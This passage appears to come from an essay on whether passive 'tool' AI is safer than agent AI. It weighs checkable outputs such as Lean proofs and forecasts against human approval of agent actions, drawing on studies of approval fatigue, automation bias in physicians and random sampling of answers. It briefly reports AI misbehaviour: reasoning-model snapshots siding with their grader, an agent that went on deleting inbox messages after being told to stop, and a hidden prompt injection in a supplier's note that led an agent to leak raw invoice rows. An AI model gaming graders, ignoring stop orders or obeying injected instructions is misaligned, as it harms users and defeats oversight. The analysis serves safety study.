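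Keeping the choices internal does not make a system safe. Bostrom warned that a tool with a powerful enough internal search might come up with a plan that starts with getting more computing power and removing anyone likely to interrupt. He thought it would be better in that case to build an agent openly, so that the programmers could see what it was aiming at. Reasoning models also get their skill from training that scores their answers, and that kind of training produced the o3 snapshots that sided with the grader.

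Access to software, the next step up, helps much more when the model needs a fact it can look up than when it has to work something out. In OpenAI's results from early 2025 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, GPT-4o got 38% right from memory, and a version that searched the web got 90%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, OpenAI reported that o3 scored 20.3% without software and 24.9% when it could browse and run Python.

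Searching also requires very little agency. A fixed script can run one search per question and paste the results into the prompt. The model can then answer whether Friday's flight to Lisbon is running without choosing anything. LawZero's plan for Scientist AI similarly separates the model from the search by using ordinary code to fetch the evidence.

Branwen's argument is strongest where nobody has written the answer down. Reading can't show whether an untested compound is poisonous, so somebody has to run the experiment. A system that picks the experiments will learn faster than one that takes whatever data arrives, as with the glue. The predictors also already depend heavily on agents, because the text they learn from is largely a record of people who tried things and wrote down what happened. By 2026, some of it is a record of AI agents doing the same. Intelligence does seem to need agency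 somewhere, though not necessarily in the system that answers the question.

Getting intelligence from RL carries safety risks. Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree to limit how low their loss may go until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan objected that companies would respond by doing more RL, which Kaplan considers riskier. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the exchange, Anthropic has thousands of RL training environments, and there is evidence that flaws in some of them contributed to recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, limiting the passive part of training would push developers towards the part that makes models into agents.

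### Proofs that need no trust

The strongest case for passive output is an answer that people can check without trusting its source. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. The determinant can be computed quickly, but the proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid.

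Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by the rules, so a persuasive tone makes no difference. People still have to check that the theorem statement means what they think it means, which takes some expertise but far less than following the proof. A very cautious owner could have the computer report only that the proof passed. Nobody would then read anything the AI had written, so an oracle trying to manipulate its keepers would have no means of doing so.

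The finished proof doesn't show whether a passive system can match an agent at the hardest intellectual work, because it looks the same whether a model wrote it in one reply or worked on it for a week. Extended work is much more likely for a result of this size. A model that works with Lean typically writes a step, runs the checker, reads the error and tries again, possibly thousands of times. By most definitions that is an agent, because it takes many steps, uses software and keeps to one aim throughout.

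It is an unusual agent, though, because it acts only inside a proof checker. AlphaGo similarly acted only on a Go board, where it could lose a million games without hurting anyone. In fields like these, a developer can let a system search, experiment and learn from its mistakes, all of which Branwen says it needs to do, without connecting it to anything outside. The main requirement is that the sandbox really is closed, and the incidents of 2026 show that developers can't assume it is.

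### Forecasts and other answers

Passive output has also done well in forecasting. AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). It was the first AI win in the contest, which is open to people and machines. In a separate comparison on questions from May to August, ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026). The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025.

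The bots fall between a single query and an agent. Metaculus's starter program for entrants looks up news about the question, asks a model for several forecasts and submits the median. A programmer fixed those steps in advance, and the output is one number. Entrants can build something more elaborate, but a forecasting contest gives a bot no task beyond answering the question.

People can judge the accuracy of forecasts only by checking many of them after the outcomes are known. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. Under the logarithmic penalty used for language models, the first forecaster does better by about 0.022 per question on average, but luck moves the difference on any one question by about 0.20. It takes roughly 350 resolved questions before the gap is twice the size of the noise. A company could collect that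 many about sales or the weather. Nobody can collect that many about whether a particular new technology leads to war, and a good record on sales figures is not much of a guide to a question like that.

Other problems allow other kinds of check, and most leave something over that people have to take on trust:

| Problem | What people can check | What they still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Every step, by computer | That the formal statement means what they intended |
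| Factors of a large number | The answer, by multiplying | Nothing |
| A trip to Lisbon for under £250 | That the trip exists and what it costs | That there is no cheaper one |
| Software | How it behaves on the tests | How it behaves otherwise |
| Forecasts | Average accuracy, after the events | Any single forecast when it matters |
| A new drug | Its effects, in a slow and costly trial | Effects that the trial did not look for |
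| Advice about a quarrel | Very little | Nearly everything |

When answers can be checked but checking them all would take too much work, people can check a random sample, an idea Branwen credits to Bostrom. Suppose an oracle gives 1,000 answers and ten of them are harmful. Checking 50 at random has about a 40% chance of finding at least one harmful answer, and checking 300 has about a 97% chance. This works well against an oracle that is careless or misbehaves repeatedly. It does little against one that gives a single bad answer, because a sample of 300 would miss that answer 70% of the time.

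AI has improved fastest on the problems near the top of the table, because developers can use the same checks as rewards in RL. These are also the problems where people least need to trust the system, since they can check its answers. The early writers mostly wanted an oracle for questions further down, such as how to cure a disease or how to make a more powerful AI safe. A system's skill at proofs gives people no way to check its answers to those questions.

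## Does it help if a person carries out the answer?

When no computer can check an answer, Tool AI relies on the person who decides whether to act on it. That person can judge a plan before anything happens, has some time to notice a mistake, and can refuse to carry it out. In 2012 Yudkowsky asked how much safety this adds and admitted he couldn't say precisely.

A rough version of the sum is easy to write down. If a share b of the proposed actions is harmful, and the person catches a share c of those, the share that goes ahead and does harm is

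b × (1 − c).

Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 actions and ten are harmful. A person who catches nine in ten of the harmful actions lets one through, while a person who catches one in seven lets through eight or nine. How much the person helps therefore depends on c, the share of harmful actions they catch, and people could only guess at c until they had general AI systems to supervise.

### Reasons to expect a weak check

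A plan may be too complicated for the people carrying it out to judge. A hospital could carry out every step of an AI's 400-page reorganisation plan by hand without knowing what effect the steps would have together, so its managers would be following the plan on trust.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* reports Stuart Armstrong's point that a summary of a plan may leave out the drawback people would care about most, or present the plan in the most attractive light. This can happen without any deceit. For example, a list that ranks flights to Lisbon by price, time and changes will leave out the fact that one airline is close to bankruptcy unless somebody thought to include it.

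Branwen adds that people check a tool less as they come to trust it and lose the skill to check, like drivers who follow GPS directions. Google Maps, Karnofsky's own example, also shows a limit to individual approval. Every driver can reject a route, but when thousands accept, the traffic changes and driving in the area can get worse for everyone, which no driver could have foreseen by checking the map more carefully.

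### Approving without reading

Coding agents have given these worries a large practical test. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Two other figures are more telling: 62% of users have at some point switched the requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests off.

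People also become more likely to let an AI agent act without approving each step as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure is over 40%.

Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, of whom 64% said they often approve at least one type of agent action, such as reading sensitive files or running destructive commands, without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, the share was 61%. It was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents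 than among those who didn't (70% against 43%). Heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent all developers, though few people have an obvious reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

Close supervision also removes much of the benefit of using an agent. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that following an agent too closely makes a user "more of a maintainer of AI".

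Anthropic also ran an experiment that gives a value for c. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check of each command by another model blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused only six that the check had allowed, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

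Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Developers with their own files at stake would probably catch more. But the early critics predicted the drop over a session, and Anthropic's rivals have noticed something similar. Gomes and McPeak write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that users of the coding tool Cursor stop reading carefully after enough repeated requests.

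In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for individual and team customers, so a second AI, rather than a person, now decides whether to refuse routine commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

Setting rules in advance, which might spare people the fatigue of approving every action, protected them less in one experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some were asked to approve or refuse each action, some relied on a model to review the actions, and some wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Those who wrote rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer of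 the excess actions than those who were asked about each one. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to decide on actions one by one, and they mostly said yes. Of the 148 excess actions that went ahead under the rules, 133 had a person's approval.

A person who refuses an action also needs a way to enforce the refusal. Yan recalls a safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages from her inbox, although she had instructed it to confirm before acting, and carried on when she told it to stop. Unlike an instruction in a prompt, a scaffold that halts before every deletion doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

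### When the drawback is out of sight

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to Armstrong's worry. In its example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine to anyone who sees only that step.

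Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, in one of four formats.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next step | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the command as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
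| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Better information cut unsafe approvals by more than half. Most of the gain came from showing people more facts, and the further improvement from stating the combined effect could be due to chance. Even the best-informed group approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, although these volunteers knew their job was to review and half of the requests they saw were unsafe. Those conditions should have kept them more alert than a developer who sees one bad request in several hundred.

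The better format, the full description, also takes twice as long as the short one. Someone handling 100 requests a day would spend about 27 minutes on short descriptions and 55 on full ones, so the people who most need the details are the most tempted to skip them.

Programmers have a similar problem with finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed its tests, and sometimes code with a defect that the tests missed. They readily spotted the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects. When they missed a defect and rated their confidence, the rating was four or five out of five in 79% of cases.

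A visible failure made people more careful only briefly. They caught half the silent defects that came right after one, but one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The sample is very small, though it suggests that reviewers will be less careful when a usually correct system makes a mistake.

Skill in Python helped people catch silent defects, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Beginners in Python caught 17% of the defects and advanced programmers caught 57%. Practice at delegating apparently doesn't teach people to check the work, and if delegating also means they program less, they may get worse at checking.

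### Doctors and wrong advice

In medicine, researchers can give experts questions with known answers, plant an error in the advice and count how many follow it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then again after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

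When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept their answer 65% of the time. They did so in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one source did. Karnofsky had expected a tool that displayed its reasoning to be easier to check. Here the display helped people correct their own mistakes, but it also made some of the AI's mistakes more convincing.

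Training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six invented patients, with the option of consulting ChatGPT's suggestions. Those who received unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, while those whose suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. About 70% of each group used the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

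*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study that found a far larger effect in 27 radiologists reading mammograms. The AI's first ten suggestions were all correct, which established its credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated, and users would probably stop trusting a real system that was wrong so often.

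Studies of pathologists report much smaller figures. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. A trial of AI-assisted lung diagnosis, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), found the same kind of error in 0.2% of observations.

These percentages include all the cases in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. In the lung trial it was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations, and pathologists followed it into error in 12 of those, or a tenth. They still did much better than the dermatologists, which shows that experts can resist bad advice when they are reading material they know well. Experts may still not benefit from the advice, though. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, it changed experts' minds for the better 29 times and for the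 worse 38 times.

Ordinary clinics may also differ from experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepares patients' referrals, found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians who had its help and those of physicians who didn't. The physicians evidently did not copy the chatbot's conclusions wholesale, but the result would look the same if they had paid it little attention.

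A harder problem for Tool AI is that the person may not improve on the machine at all. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises randomised trials in which physicians working with a language model did not automatically do better than the model alone. If a person adds little accuracy, the reason to keep them is that they might stop a rare disaster, and the experiments with dangerous commands cast doubt on whether they can.

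### Where people do step in

Experienced users of agents still supervise them. In Anthropic's study, experienced users of Claude Code had stopped approving each step, but they watched it work and interrupted it in about 9% of its turns, compared with about 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters".

People's reasons for interrupting agents show that they notice a misunderstanding much more reliably than they spot a dangerous command among dozens of routine ones. Nearly a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% came when Claude was slow or doing too much. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. People know what they want better than the agent does,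 so they notice when it is doing something else.

This may also explain why Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests to take a single step. To judge a plan, they have to compare its approach with their own intentions, which is close to what Karnofsky wanted a tool's user to do. Some users surely reject plans over matters of taste that have nothing to do with safety.

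Some people decide which actions to review by what is at stake. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who leaves approvals to the automated check for all his own coding, but reviews each action himself when the work touches other teams. Reviewing only irreversible actions, for example, could save a great deal of effort, because they appeared to make up only 0.8% of agents' actions in Anthropic's data.

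Someone or something still has to pick out the eight, and sending report.csv would look like an ordinary email to an approved address. On complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. That is useful, but a check that starts when the agent asks for it depends on the system being checked. People are also less involved in harder tasks. Among agents that Anthropic's customers build, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones.

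### How success wears the check away

Separating planning from acting helps most when the person understands the subject, has a few important decisions to make and can see the relevant evidence, as when a surgeon considers an AI's recommendation before an operation. It helps less when a developer is clicking through the eightieth request of the afternoon, even though the software separates the two steps in the same way.

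Human approval also becomes a weaker check as the AI improves. Suppose an early system gets one action in ten wrong and its user catches half the errors, so 5% of actions do harm. A later system gets one in a thousand wrong, and its user, who has mostly stopped paying attention, catches 5% of the errors. Fewer than 0.1% of actions now do harm, so the user is much safer. But the approval step stops only one error per 20,000 actions, which adds to the commercial pressure to drop it.

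Removing the human step is reasonable if the concern is honest mistakes, which become rarer as systems get better. But Yudkowsky was worried about a system whose one bad plan looks as good as all the others, and removing the step is a poor choice there, because people will accept the bad plan after seeing so many good ones. If the plan is also too complex to judge, the person still has time to think and can refuse, but has no better reason to refuse it than any of the good plans.
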